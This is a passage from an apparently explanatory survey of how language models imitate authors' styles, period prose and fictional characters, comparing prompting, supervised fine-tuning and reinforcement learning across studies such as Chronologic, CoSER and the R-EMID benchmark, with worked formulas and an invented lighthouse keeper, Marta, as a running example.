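The experts' judgments are the better evidence about style, because the general readers hardly agreed with one another. The experts clearly preferred the human writers' style before fine-tuning and the model's after it. Across both groups of readers, the fine-tuned model beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of training text, which ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, made no visible difference. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but that price is for a finished book, while the model's output is raw text.

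The comparison is not quite even. When a fine-tuned model copied a passage or left out some of the content, the researchers generated a new excerpt, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrases. The fine-tuned models had also learned from complete works, while the prompt held only 20 excerpts, so part of the gain may come from seeing more text. Many current models can take several whole novels in a prompt, but the study didn't test how well that would work.

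### Writing as if it were 1914

Marta's style belongs partly to her period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. The prompt gave the date and either one or 20 examples. A small model trained to date texts then estimated when each continuation had been written. They compared these estimates with those for real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, so extra examples didn't help. Most of GPT-4o's continuations sounded like twenty-first-century writing.

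Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages lowered the divergence to 0.002. GPT-1914, a very small model that the researchers trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, though its text was less coherent.

People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, and wrote a question that each passage answered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on some of these and tested it on the rest. Expert raters found 80% of its answers plausible for 1914, against 64% for prompted GPT-4o and 48% for prompted GPT-4o mini. But the raters found plausibility very hard to judge, so the researchers showed new experts four unlabelled answers and asked them to find the real one. The new experts picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o mini's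 4%. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices.

Newer models need less help imitating the writing of a given date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. One classifier estimates the date of an answer, and another estimates whether a person of the period or a language model wrote it. Both scores are scaled so that 100 matches real passages of the same date and length. A Claude model judges whether an answer fits its setting, on a scale where real passages average 90.

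| Model | Right date | Sounds human | Fits the setting | Fills gaps in a text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.6 | 5.7 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 65.8 | 11.9 | 44.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 38.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 99.3 | 23.7 | 71.4 | 93.0 |

With only a prompt, GPT-6 Astra writes prose that matches the period almost perfectly by date but still sounds like a language model's. Researchers found that recent models exaggerate the unusual features of old prose. They use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them, and they make women too pious.

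Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on just 340 examples removed most of what made its writing sound machine-generated, but the model became much worse at filling in a missing clause or sentence sensibly. Its score on factual and reasoning questions also fell, from 68.9 to 62.7, though the drop could be due to chance. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues advise against giving the "sounds human" score much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily. The table doesn't show what fine-tuning would do for a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

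### Habits that a description doesn't name

An 1888 textbook in the *Chronologic* collection says "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model answers the same question about blood with "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." Every word in the model's sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrase also allows for other causes, while "real cause" rules them out. Someone describing the style of Victorian textbooks would be unlikely to list these differences.

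Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model an author's word choices without anyone having to list them. Training makes those choices more probable, especially the ones the model had given low probability. Samples in a prompt contain the same choices, but the model has to infer them from a few pages, and its post-training biases it towards an assistant's prose.

The study of novelists offers some indirect support. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a prompted excerpt, the less the expert readers liked it. Three features of the text, including the density of clichés, accounted for only about a quarter of this effect. The rest may come from habits that have no name, or the researchers may have measured the wrong features. The detector flagged 97% of the models' excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% after.

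A writer's omissions can be just as hard to describe. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 several sentences about sleeves and asked which ones came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly identified a model's imitation, pointing out that the sentence named no fabric and ended by praising the "light and graceful effect". A genuine description ended after listing the materials. In a related test, reasoning models shown one of their own weak answers beside the real passage chose the real one 71% to 84% of the time. A developer who can't fine-tune could therefore have the model write several versions and compare them with real samples, though the study didn't test this.

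### Ordinary people and a handful of samples

Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave six models five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers, along with a summary of a new text to write in that writer's style. The table shows how often authorship attribution models ranked the writer being imitated among their top five guesses.

| Kind of writing | Real texts | GPT-4o, five samples | GPT-4o, no samples |
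| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 94.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Email | 79.8% | 59.7% | 28.6% |
| Forum posts | 89.7% | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 39.4% | 17.2% |

The samples contributed almost nothing to the apparently strong result for news. Journalists tend to keep to their own subjects, so the summary alone is enough to identify them. Samples helped most with email. On forums and blogs, where people write more informally, the imitations were still very different from the writers' own writing.

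Using ten samples instead of two changed little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. For email, the average score across three models fell from 69% to 36%. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suspect that a narrow selection doesn't show the full range of a person's style. For Marta, pages from a calm week, a wreck and an inspection would probably work better than five pages about fog.

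Training is also possible when each person has supplied only a few samples. Popp and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on many scientists at once, with three abstracts by the target author in the prompt. This resembles role-conditioned fine-tuning, but with samples in place of a description. They tested it on 328 scientists who were not in the training data. Their classifier recognised the author in 22.9% of abstracts generated without samples, 18.3% with samples in the prompt, and 37.5% with both the samples and the adapter. It recognised the author in 41.5% of real abstracts.

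However, the adapter's abstracts were often repetitive. An LLM judge preferred them to the real ones only 39.0% of the time, compared with 97.4% for abstracts written without samples. The judge favours machine-written text, so only the difference between the two rates matters. As a compromise, a second network trained to read the three abstracts and produce a separate adapter for each author reached 31.4% recognition with a preference rate of 95.5%. The base model had only 4 billion weights, and the much larger GPT-4o improved in both style and quality when fine-tuned on novelists' work, so training may not reduce quality in general.

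### Copied phrases and borrowed topics

Wang, Lau and colleagues tested how well language models imitate 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Each model had to write a passage with given content in a given author's style. Six classifiers judged the style, and two language models judged whether the passage kept to the requested content. The easiest way to sound like an author is to repeat what the author wrote, so the researchers also measured copying with BLEU, which counts short runs of words that also occur in the author's books.

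| Method | Recognised as the author | Keeps to the content | Overlap with the author's books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Prompted GPT-4 covered the requested content but didn't match the writer's style. Plain fine-tuning brought the style much closer, but the model copied more and often strayed from the request. For example, a model fine-tuned this way on Marta's logbooks might respond to a question about her breakfast by describing a ship in the fog.

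The researchers' own method, EDITORS, tries to hide the subject matter from the model while it learns the style. A language model first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements of fact. The researchers train a temporary adapter on these statements and find the directions in the model's activations to which that adapter responds most strongly. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, then an activation $x$ becomes

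$$x'=x-VV^{\top}x$$

This subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along the content directions, and the final adapter learns from what remains. Removing 16 directions instead of 4 raised the content score from 54.7 to 69.5 and lowered the overlap from 29.4 to 25.1, with little change in style. This suggests that much of the copying isn't needed for the style. But four of the six classifiers were trained with EDITORS, and no human readers checked the result.

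A simpler precaution is to search the output for runs of words from the training texts, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. For famous authors, this search has to go beyond the training texts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on one author's novels can make a model reproduce long passages of other authors' books that it memorised in pretraining.

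### Subjects the writer never treated

There is very little evidence on whether a learned style carries over to new subjects. Training on summaries and excerpts teaches a model how an author expresses the contents in $C_a$. If Marta never wrote about opera, her logbooks don't directly show how she would review one, so the model has to extrapolate.

In the closest test, Popp and colleagues had their trained model write up one scientist's papers in the style of another. The classifier identified the scientist being imitated 0.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers say they can't tell whether the style failed to carry over or the classifier couldn't recognise it without that scientist's usual subject.

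There is more reason for optimism about imitating the style of a period. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was trained on 160 books and tested on questions from other books. The training books had many authors and subjects but shared a period, so the model was less likely to mistake a topic for the style. A single author's work has much less of this variety. Human readers could judge whether an opera review sounds like Marta, but Chakrabarty and colleagues took every subject from the imitated author's own books.

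## Testing on unfamiliar characters, users and dialogues

If a developer trains a model on lines from a hundred characters and tests it on other lines from the same characters, a good score shows that the model learned those characters. It is weak evidence about how the model would play a character outside that set, such as Marta Quill. RoleLLM provides a better test by including ten characters who weren't in the training data. Even then, the test's design can make a method look stronger or weaker than it is.

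### What a fair test needs

Characters from one novel share a setting, a plot and an author's way of writing dialogue. Training a model on Anna Karenina's scenes also exposes it to much of Vronsky's story, so a test should hold out whole works from training as well as whole characters. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArcANE*, trained models on 12 novels and tested them on 25 characters from five other books, including *Don Quixote* and the Harry Potter series. They checked whether the models play characters as they are at a given point in the story. For example, when a former bully asks for help, Harry should refuse early in the series and accept late in it.

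Leaving a book out of the fine-tuning data doesn't make it unfamiliar to the model, because the pretraining data probably included it. Song and colleagues therefore added two obscure novels, each downloaded about 1,100 times a month from Project Gutenberg, compared with 81,000 for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. An invented character like Marta avoids this problem if nobody has published her profile.

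A fair test also changes one thing at a time. If a child questions Marta in Korean for two hundred turns and the replies are poor, the developer can't tell whether the child, the language or the length caused the problem. A better test starts from a familiar case, changes each of these separately, and then combines them.

Finally, the test should include an untrained model with a good role prompt for comparison. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B only the character's name and the current chapter, and it scored 43.7 out of 100. When they added an account of how the character had changed up to that chapter, it scored 50.1. A version trained with SFT and DPO scored 49.9 without the account and 60.4 with it. A developer who tested both models with only the bare prompt would have seen a six-point gain from training, but a better prompt alone gives about the same gain. Training still added about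 ten points when both models had the better prompt.

### A benchmark with three kinds of change

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of about 17,000 samples to vary the user, the character and the dialogue separately. Each sample contains descriptions of the user and the character, a dialogue and a reference reply. Language models wrote almost all of this text, using web searches to fill in the characters. The training data are four-turn dialogues between English-speaking users and characters based on real people, such as the South Korean pianist Yiruma.

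| Test | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Users | German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean language and background |
| Characters | fictional characters from literature, film, theatre and games |
| Dialogues, by turn | two dialogues merged into one of eight turns, sometimes with abrupt changes of subject |
| Dialogues, by word | a word or phrase in the last question, chosen so that the right reply changes |

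In one example, changing one word turns the user's planned travel blog into a poetry blog, so Yiruma's advice should now be about poetry.

The test of new users changes other things besides the user. An English sample describes the user in a few short sentences about paddle boarding and cabins, while the German sample has a long profile under six headings and a dialogue entirely in German. A German user who writes in English would be a cleaner test of background. The dialogues in this test also differ more from the training data than those in the test of new dialogues, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.36 to 0.41 compared with 0.25.

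The test of new characters has a similar problem, because its characters are both new and fictional. The test on familiar data apparently reuses people from training, since the benchmark's 6,681 characters are exactly the sum of the 2,140 in the training data and the 4,541 fictional ones. Adding real people who were absent from training would show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty alone.

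Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train eleven Qwen and Llama models on the training data. They averaged the scores of three judge models (Qwen3 235B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which compared each reply with the reference. In general, the further the test inputs were from the training inputs, the more performance fell.

### R-EMID

Judges can tell a developer that replies got worse, but not how much each kind of change contributed. Li and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, R-EMID (reasoning-based effective mutual information difference). Mutual information is how much you can learn about one thing from another, in this case about the reply from the input. The reply "Gulls talk enough" depends heavily on the input, because Marta is likely to say it and Ezra Pike, the cheerful ferryman, is not. "What a great question!" barely depends on the input, because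 any character could say it.

To estimate the mutual information for $N$ samples, the researchers compute

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,r_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j\mid x_i,r_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the reply to it, and $r_i$ is reasoning about what a good reply should contain. The left-hand average pairs each reply with its own input, and the right-hand average pairs every reply with every input. The result is large when replies fit their own inputs much better than they fit other inputs.

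R-EMI compares the model's replies with the reference replies, and R-EMID is the drop in R-EMI from familiar data $P$ to new data $Q$:

$$\text{R-EMI}_P=\hat I_P(\text{model's replies})-\hat I_P(\text{reference replies})$$

$$\text{R-EMID}=\text{R-EMI}_P-\text{R-EMI}_Q$$

Suppose the mutual information on familiar data is 0.45 for the model and 0.50 for the references, so R-EMI is −0.05. On new data the values are 0.36 and 0.48, so R-EMI is −0.12. R-EMID is then −0.05 − (−0.12) = 0.07. A higher R-EMI means better replies, and a higher R-EMID means a larger drop in reply quality on the new data.

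A separate model, trained with RL, writes the reasoning $r_i$. Without this reasoning, the measure correlated only weakly with the judges' scores, but with it the correlation was strong across 121 combinations of models and tests. The measure costs about $0.54 for 1,500 samples, compared with $6.75 for Claude as a judge. The definition makes the reasoning depend on the input alone, but the prompt that Li and colleagues print for producing it also includes the reference reply. The measure may therefore partly reward resemblance to one particular answer, as RoleLLM's word-overlap scores did.

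### The worst case, in numbers

Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the loss:

$$\text{R-EMID}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\;\hat H\left(\sqrt{D_u}+\sqrt{D_a}+\sqrt{D_d}\right)+8\Delta^{1/4}$$

$D_u$, $D_a$ and $D_d$ are the Jensen–Shannon divergences between training and test data for users, characters and dialogues. $\hat H$ measures how open the choice of reply is. It is the largest sum, over all inputs, of the entropy (uncertainty) of the correct replies and the entropy of the model's replies. $\Delta$ is an upper limit on how far the model's replies as a whole differ from the reference replies, on familiar and new data together. The derivation assumes that the correct replies to a given input are the same in the familiar and new data.

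Take invented values for a test with very different users, a slightly different character and somewhat different dialogues: $D_u=0.49$, $D_a=0.04$, $D_d=0.16$, $\hat H=2$ and $\Delta=0.0016$. The limit is

$$0.816\times 2\times(0.7+0.2+0.4)+8\times 0.2\approx 2.12+1.60=3.72$$

The users contribute more than half of the 2.12. If $D_u$ fell to 0.04, the limit would fall to about 2.9. If nothing changed at all, the limit would still be 1.6, although the true loss would be zero. Because of the fourth root, a sixteenfold cut in $\Delta$ would only halve that 1.6. The invented $\hat H$ is also low. A 20-word reply with two equally likely choices for each word has an entropy of about 14, and a single open-ended question can set $\hat H$ for the whole test. Measured losses are typically a few hundredths to a few tenths, so a limit of 3.72 guarantees very little.

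The derivation makes the bound looser still. It starts from an earlier result that has $\sqrt{2D_X}$, where $D_X$ is the divergence of the whole input, in place of the three roots and their constant. To split this into three parts, Li and colleagues leave out the terms for how users, characters and dialogues depend on one another, arguing that these change little. Strictly, this step is valid only if the three divergences are equal, and for German users they are 0.50, 0.22 and 0.36. Taking three separate square roots then inflates the total. For German users the new factor is 1.45, while $\sqrt{2D_X}$ can't exceed 1.41 even when old and new inputs have nothing in common.

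The formula is therefore more useful for ranking risks than for guaranteeing anything. Its correlation with the measured loss was 0.63 for changes of user and about 0.45 for changes of character or dialogue. Li and colleagues report limits between 0.100 and 0.115 for one model. These values are too small for ordinary entropies, so the researchers presumably rescaled the terms. They acknowledge that the bound isn't tight.

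### Which training methods held up

Li and colleagues then compared training methods on base versions of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives R-EMI, averaged over the five groups of users and the four kinds of fictional character.

| Method | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, new users | Qwen, fictional characters | Llama, familiar | Llama, new users | Llama, fictional characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
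| Five examples in the prompt, no training | −0.065 | −0.283 | −0.331 | −0.096 | −0.507 | −0.541 |
| SFT | −0.067 | −0.076 | −0.083 | −0.052 | −0.176 | −0.059 |
| SFT with added dialogues | −0.090 | −0.068 | −0.089 | −0.079 | −0.167 | −0.060 |
| SFT with copied reasoning | −0.121 | −0.135 | −0.123 | −0.107 | −0.170 | −0.086 |
| SFT, then RL | −0.050 | −0.063 | −0.056 | −0.034 | −0.177 | −0.046 |

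The researchers conclude that a change of users is the greatest risk. This is clearly true for Llama after SFT, but fictional characters were about as hard for Qwen. Llama's score also varied widely with the users' language, from −0.065 for German to −0.373 for Chinese. The Chinese result seems to reflect a weakness in writing Chinese after training on English dialogues, more than trouble with unfamiliar kinds of people.

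RL was the only standard method that helped fairly consistently. It beat SFT in 18 of the 24 comparisons (12 tests on each model), and the average over the 12 tests rose from −0.057 to −0.041 for Qwen and from −0.093 to −0.087 for Llama. The gains were small, and on eight-turn dialogues RL did slightly worse than SFT with both models. The reward also depended on how well a reply matched the reference, which is close to what R-EMI measures, so the comparison somewhat favours RL.

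Adding about 3,000 more dialogues slightly worsened Qwen's average and slightly improved Llama's. Li and colleagues note that a developer usually doesn't know which unfamiliar characters to prepare for. Training on reasoning copied from a much larger model lowered both averages, but reasoning can help if the model develops its own. Using RL to improve the model's reasoning and replies together gave the best averages, −0.026 and −0.058.

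The row without training is the closest the study comes to a prompted baseline. For each test case, the researchers retrieved the five most similar training samples and put them in the prompt. On familiar data this worked as well as SFT for Qwen, but it did far worse on new users and characters, perhaps because all the examples came from familiar ones. The models were also base models, not chat models trained to follow a role prompt. The study therefore compares ways of training, but it doesn't show whether a developer with an ordinary chat model should train it or just write a good prompt.

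### How reinforcement learning rewards a role

Xu and colleagues start from a common RL method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes five replies to the same prompt, and each gets a reward $R$. The advantage of a reply is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A=\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose five replies written as Marta score 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the best reply has an advantage of about 1.6 and the worst about −1.6. Training makes the words of the best reply more probable and those of the worst less probable, while the three average replies have no effect.

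The reward combines an automatic format check with an LLM judge's scores for the reasoning and the answer. The judge's criteria include fidelity to the profile, attention to what the other person said, and whether the reply moves the scene along, for example with a question or an invitation. The last criterion suits most role-play, but "Gulls talk enough" might lose points under it, so training could make Marta chattier than her profile allows.

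Ordinary GRPO gives every word in a reply the same advantage. If Marta's best reply contains a stock gesture such as a distant gaze, training reinforces the gaze along with everything else. Role-aware policy optimization (RAPO), the researchers' own method, gives more weight to the words that depend on the profile. It finds those words using $s$, the difference in entropy without and with the profile. With their settings, the weight of a word is

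$$w=\begin{cases}1+\min(|s|,\,0.2) & \text{if } A\ge 0 \text{ and } |s|\ge 0.1\\ 1-\min(|s|,\,0.1) & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } |s|\ge 0.1\\ 1 & \text{if } |s|<0.1\end{cases}$$

In the earlier example, Marta's profile gave the opening word an $s$ of about 1.39, so that word gets a weight of 1.2 in a good reply and 0.9 in a bad one. A word that the profile doesn't affect keeps a weight of 1. The model therefore learns more from distinctive choices in good replies and is penalised less for them in bad ones, which should make it more likely to keep trying them.

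On CoSER, the benchmark of scenes from novels, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 41.3 without training, 45.8 with GRPO and 47.7 with RAPO. Both trained versions also reasoned before replying. Five doctoral students preferred RAPO's scenes to those of the untrained models in 70% of comparisons, and to those of other RL methods in 55% to 60%.

But this model's score for fidelity to the character was almost the same after RAPO (37.5) as before training (37.4), while after GRPO it was 34.5. The new weights offset the loss of fidelity caused by ordinary RL, and the overall gain came from scores such as human-likeness and consistency with the story. Two other models gained about four points in fidelity.

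### Does supervised fine-tuning harm generalization?

Xu and colleagues argue that SFT overfits, meaning that the model fits the training examples too closely to work well elsewhere. Their main evidence is a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on CoSER's own data. It scored 49.0 on CoSER, better than RAPO, but it scored lower than the model before fine-tuning on CharacterBench (3.50 against 3.64) and lower by a wider margin on the Chinese CharacterEval (2.87 against 3.09).

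These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuned models and the RL models were trained on different datasets. In a closer comparison, Xu and colleagues applied both methods to their own data, without reasoning, and SFT harmed performance only slightly on CharacterBench and not at all on CharacterEval. A model fine-tuned on a different role-play dataset, Crab, improved on CoSER from 41.3 to 44.8. SFT can therefore harm generalization, but it doesn't always, and the choice of data probably matters a good deal.

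A test on unfamiliar films supports the same conclusion. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe what a film clip shows, reason about it and give a character's next line. The data come from 37 well-known films. To keep the answer out of the input, the researchers ended clips from the original scripts before the line to be predicted and cropped out the subtitles. They also set aside some films, with all their characters, for a separate test.

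The reinforcement learning combines four rewards. One checks the format, another checks the description against the frames of the clip, and a third measures how close the spoken line is to the reference. The fourth measures how much the model's notes help predict the reference line. A frozen copy of a model computes the line's average log probability per token with and without the notes. The reward is the difference, minus a penalty for copying the answer into the notes. If the notes raise the average from −3.0 to −2.4, the reward is 0.6 before the penalty.

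On the films used in training, the untrained chat model averaged 69.2 and the RL model 73.1. On unfamiliar films, the scores were 69.4 and 72.7, so most of the gain carried over. The score for fitting both the character and the situation rose by 5.3 points on familiar films and 5.1 on unfamiliar ones. SFT raised the average on unfamiliar films by only 1.2 points, but the SFT model had learned from only about 2,300 examples, while the RL model learned from those and then from the rest of the training set. Wang and colleagues report a single training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

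The table sets these results beside those from the novels. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Untrained model with a role prompt | SFT | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar novels, Song and colleagues | 50.0 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| Unfamiliar films, Wang and colleagues | 69.4 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| CharacterBench, Xu and colleagues | 3.64 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| CharacterEval, Xu and colleagues | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3.16 |

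RL scores highest in every row, and SFT scores below the untrained model in only one. SFT helped most on the novels, where the training and test questions were produced by the same procedure and only the books differed. CharacterBench and CharacterEval also changed the dialogue style and the scoring method. This fits the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning generalises better to new characters than to new kinds of situation.

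RL has a large lead on the novels, but the test mostly measures what the researchers rewarded in training, which was matching the character's action and reasoning at one point in the story. On these measures, all three judges scored the RL model about nine points higher than the DPO model it started from. Another score, which training didn't reward, measures whether the character develops in the right direction across the whole story. One judge scored the RL model 5.7 points higher than the DPO model on this measure, but the other two scored it 5.0 and 5.8 points lower.

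### Why RL might transfer better

SFT pushes the model towards the exact words of a reference, including words that matter only in that scene, while RL can reward any reply that suits the character. RL also trains the model on its own attempts, which changes the model less and gives it feedback on which attempts fail. One result from the film study suggests that copying a reference too closely may be harmful. When the researchers gave 20% more weight to the reward for resembling the reference line, all three of the model's scores fell.

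Another explanation is that RL trains on more examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on mathematical problems and measuring how well the training carried over to other kinds of reasoning. In the usual comparison, SFT gets one correct solution per problem, while RL generates eight attempts. When SFT received as many samples as RL, about 138,000 including wrong answers, it generalized about as well as RL.

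SFT also worked better with solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model than with solutions from a stronger model, and it worked best with a mixture. With the right mixture and as many samples as RL, SFT generalized better than RL. But most of the solutions in that mixture came from the RL-trained model, so the developer would still have to run RL first.

None of the role-play studies matched the number of samples in this way, so their results can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data. In the nearest attempt, Li and colleagues had their fine-tuned models write five replies to each training sample, kept the one that best matched the reference, and fine-tuned on those. The scores got worse, with average R-EMI falling from −0.057 to −0.722 for Qwen and from −0.093 to −0.233 for Llama. Keeping one reply in five is still far from what Hou and colleagues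 did. Role-play also has no definitive correct answers, so a method that trains on selected replies is only as reliable as the way it selects them.

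## Moving a role into new scenes, tasks and formats

A user who has been chatting with Marta in the lamp room might next ask her to write up the logbook, or to use a software tool to send the harbourmaster a telegram. The character is the same, but the task is different, and its format may be one that the model's prompt or training never covered. If the model has learned to be Marta only in chat messages, the telegram may sound as if an assistant wrote it.

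### Character-trained models sending email

In May 2026, a researcher tested this on the models that Maiya and colleagues had released, which show a character such as the sarcastic assistant without any role prompt. The test used ten of the eleven characters, because the researcher couldn't access the misaligned one.

For comparison, each model first answered 300 ordinary chat messages. In the email test, it received a long system prompt with background and a list of tools, then a task from a user. It wrote machine-readable tool calls one at a time, receiving a simulated result after each, until it called the tool that sends an email. The researcher then ran the body of the email through Maiya and colleagues' classifier, which guesses the character behind a text.

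The results are macro-F1 scores, the average of the classifier's F1 scores for the $K$ characters. With precision $P_k$ (the share of guesses that are right) and recall $R_k$ (the share of texts found) for each character $k$,

$$F_k=\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k},\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_k$$

Suppose the sarcastic model writes 300 emails, and the classifier labels 100 of them sarcastic, along with 50 emails by other characters. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.33 and $F_k$ is 0.44. Macro-F1 gives every character equal weight, so a score of 0.45 could mean that the classifier recognises all the characters poorly, or that it recognises half of them well and the other half hardly at all.

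In chat, macro-F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In emails it fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, and some characters were much easier to recognise than others. Training still had an effect, since the original models scored about 0.09, which is chance. Models with only the first stage of character training scored 0.18 to 0.26.

The email test changed two things at once, because the model had to write an email and work through a series of tool calls. In a follow-up, the researcher removed the tools from the system prompt and asked the model to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the tool loop, and a smaller part from the email format. A model trained to play Marta might therefore write a good telegram when asked for one, but a bland one when it also has to look up the address and send it.

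### A classifier that learned from chat

The classifier was trained on chat replies, so emails were new to it as well as to the models. A low score could mean that the character was gone or that the classifier failed to detect it in an email. The follow-up makes the second explanation less likely, since the drafts were emails too and lost less of the character. But emails from the tool loop may also be shorter or more businesslike, which would leave fewer signs of the character to detect. Human readers would be a better check, partly because the classifier has to assign one of the eleven characters even to an email that fits none of them.

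The chat scores may be a little too high. The classifier was trained on replies to 500 prompts from the same collection as the 300 chat messages, so some prompts may have appeared in both. The researcher also checked the set-up against the published scores. The numbers were similar, but that doesn't confirm the set-up was right, because Maiya and colleagues got theirs from their "Tell me more" test, not from first replies.

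Some loss of character may even be desirable. When an assistant writes to a landlord on a user's behalf, sarcasm would be a mistake. But a telegram that Marta signs herself should still sound like her.

The test doesn't show that prompting would have worked better, because the researcher didn't run prompted versions of the characters on the same task. A role prompt would at least be in the model's input when it wrote the email, but so would all the instructions about tools. I would be surprised if the whole drop came from errors by the classifier, but the size of the drop is uncertain, and all three models are small.

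### Re-enacting scenes from novels

The characters in the email test were trained on chat alone. *CoSER* trains models on scenes from novels, which vary much more. The data contain 29,798 conversations among 17,966 characters, with about 13 turns each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted every conversation along with a description of the situation and each character's motive. A message can include speech, an action and a private thought that the other characters can't see. The speech comes directly from the book, but Claude sometimes inferred the actions and thoughts.

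The researchers fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on one character's messages at a time, with the scene, profile and motive in the prompt. They varied the wording and layout of the prompt and left out the plot summary, the private thoughts or the other characters' profiles about half the time. This variation should make the model less dependent on one kind of prompt.

To test a model, they have it play every character in a scene in turn. Another model decides who speaks next, and GPT-4o describes what happens around the characters, for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compares the result with the original scene, lists the flaws and gives each a severity $v$ from 1 to 5. For a scene of $n$ messages, the score is

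$$s=100-5\sum_{\text{flaws}}v+1.5\,n$$

A 12-message scene with flaws of severity 4, 3 and 3 scores 100 − 50 + 18 = 68. The 18 points compensate for the extra flaws that longer scenes collect. The judge scores human-likeness, fidelity to the character, quality of the story and consistency with the original separately, and the researchers average the four.

The 200 test scenes come from the last tenth of each book. Half are from books used in training, so the model has already learned from those characters' earlier scenes. The other half are from books the researchers held out of training.

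| Model | Later scenes from training books | Scenes from other books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| CoSER 70B | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 58.5 | 60.5 |

The prompted models also did better on the other books, so those scenes are probably easier. The gain from training therefore matters more than the raw score. For familiar characters in new scenes, training added 4.4 points to the small model and 3.3 to the large one. For unfamiliar characters, it added 2.6 and 3.8. Scores varied by a point or more between runs, so these gains don't clearly show that the benefit depends on the model having seen the character before. Both halves use the same format, though, which makes this an easier transfer than moving from chat to a tool loop.

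GPT-4o may favour its own writing. Three human annotators rated 60 scenes between them and gave CoSER 70B 6.8 out of 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.2 and GPT-4o 5.0. They gave CoSER 8B 4.6 and the untrained Llama 8B 3.6, but they didn't rate the untrained 70B model, so the scores don't show how much training helped at that size. The annotators also had the original scene to compare with, which may have raised the scores of the CoSER models, whose wording is closer to the books.

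*ACTOR* gives an example of what can go wrong when one model plays every character. In a scene about the design of a dome, an untrained Qwen model had the character Tommaso address himself by name. Both characters then described almost the same handshake instead of discussing the dome. In CoSER 8B's version, the characters avoided this repetition and one asked about the dome's shape, but they also soon drifted into general reassurance.

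Training seems to help most when the prompt explains less. When the CoSER researchers removed the characters' motives, GPT-4o's average fell by 3.6 points and Llama 8B's by 3.4, while CoSER 70B's fell by 1.4 and CoSER 8B's hardly changed. Starting each scene with its first three messages from the book raised Llama 70B's score without training from 55.5 to 62.8, a bigger gain than it got from training. Those messages also reveal where the story is going, but a developer could still open Marta's inquest with a few lines written for each witness.

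Researchers also tested the CoSER models in other formats. On LIFECHOICE, which asks what a novel's character would choose, CoSER 8B answered 69.5% of questions correctly, compared with 61.1% for Llama without this training. A version trained without the characters' private thoughts scored 59.9%, so at this size the benefit seems to depend on learning the reasons behind what characters say. In personality interviews, the trained models tended to give short, conversational answers or decline the question, so the researchers had to ask for detailed replies. The models had apparently learned both how to play a character and how people talk in novels.

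### What Marta can't know

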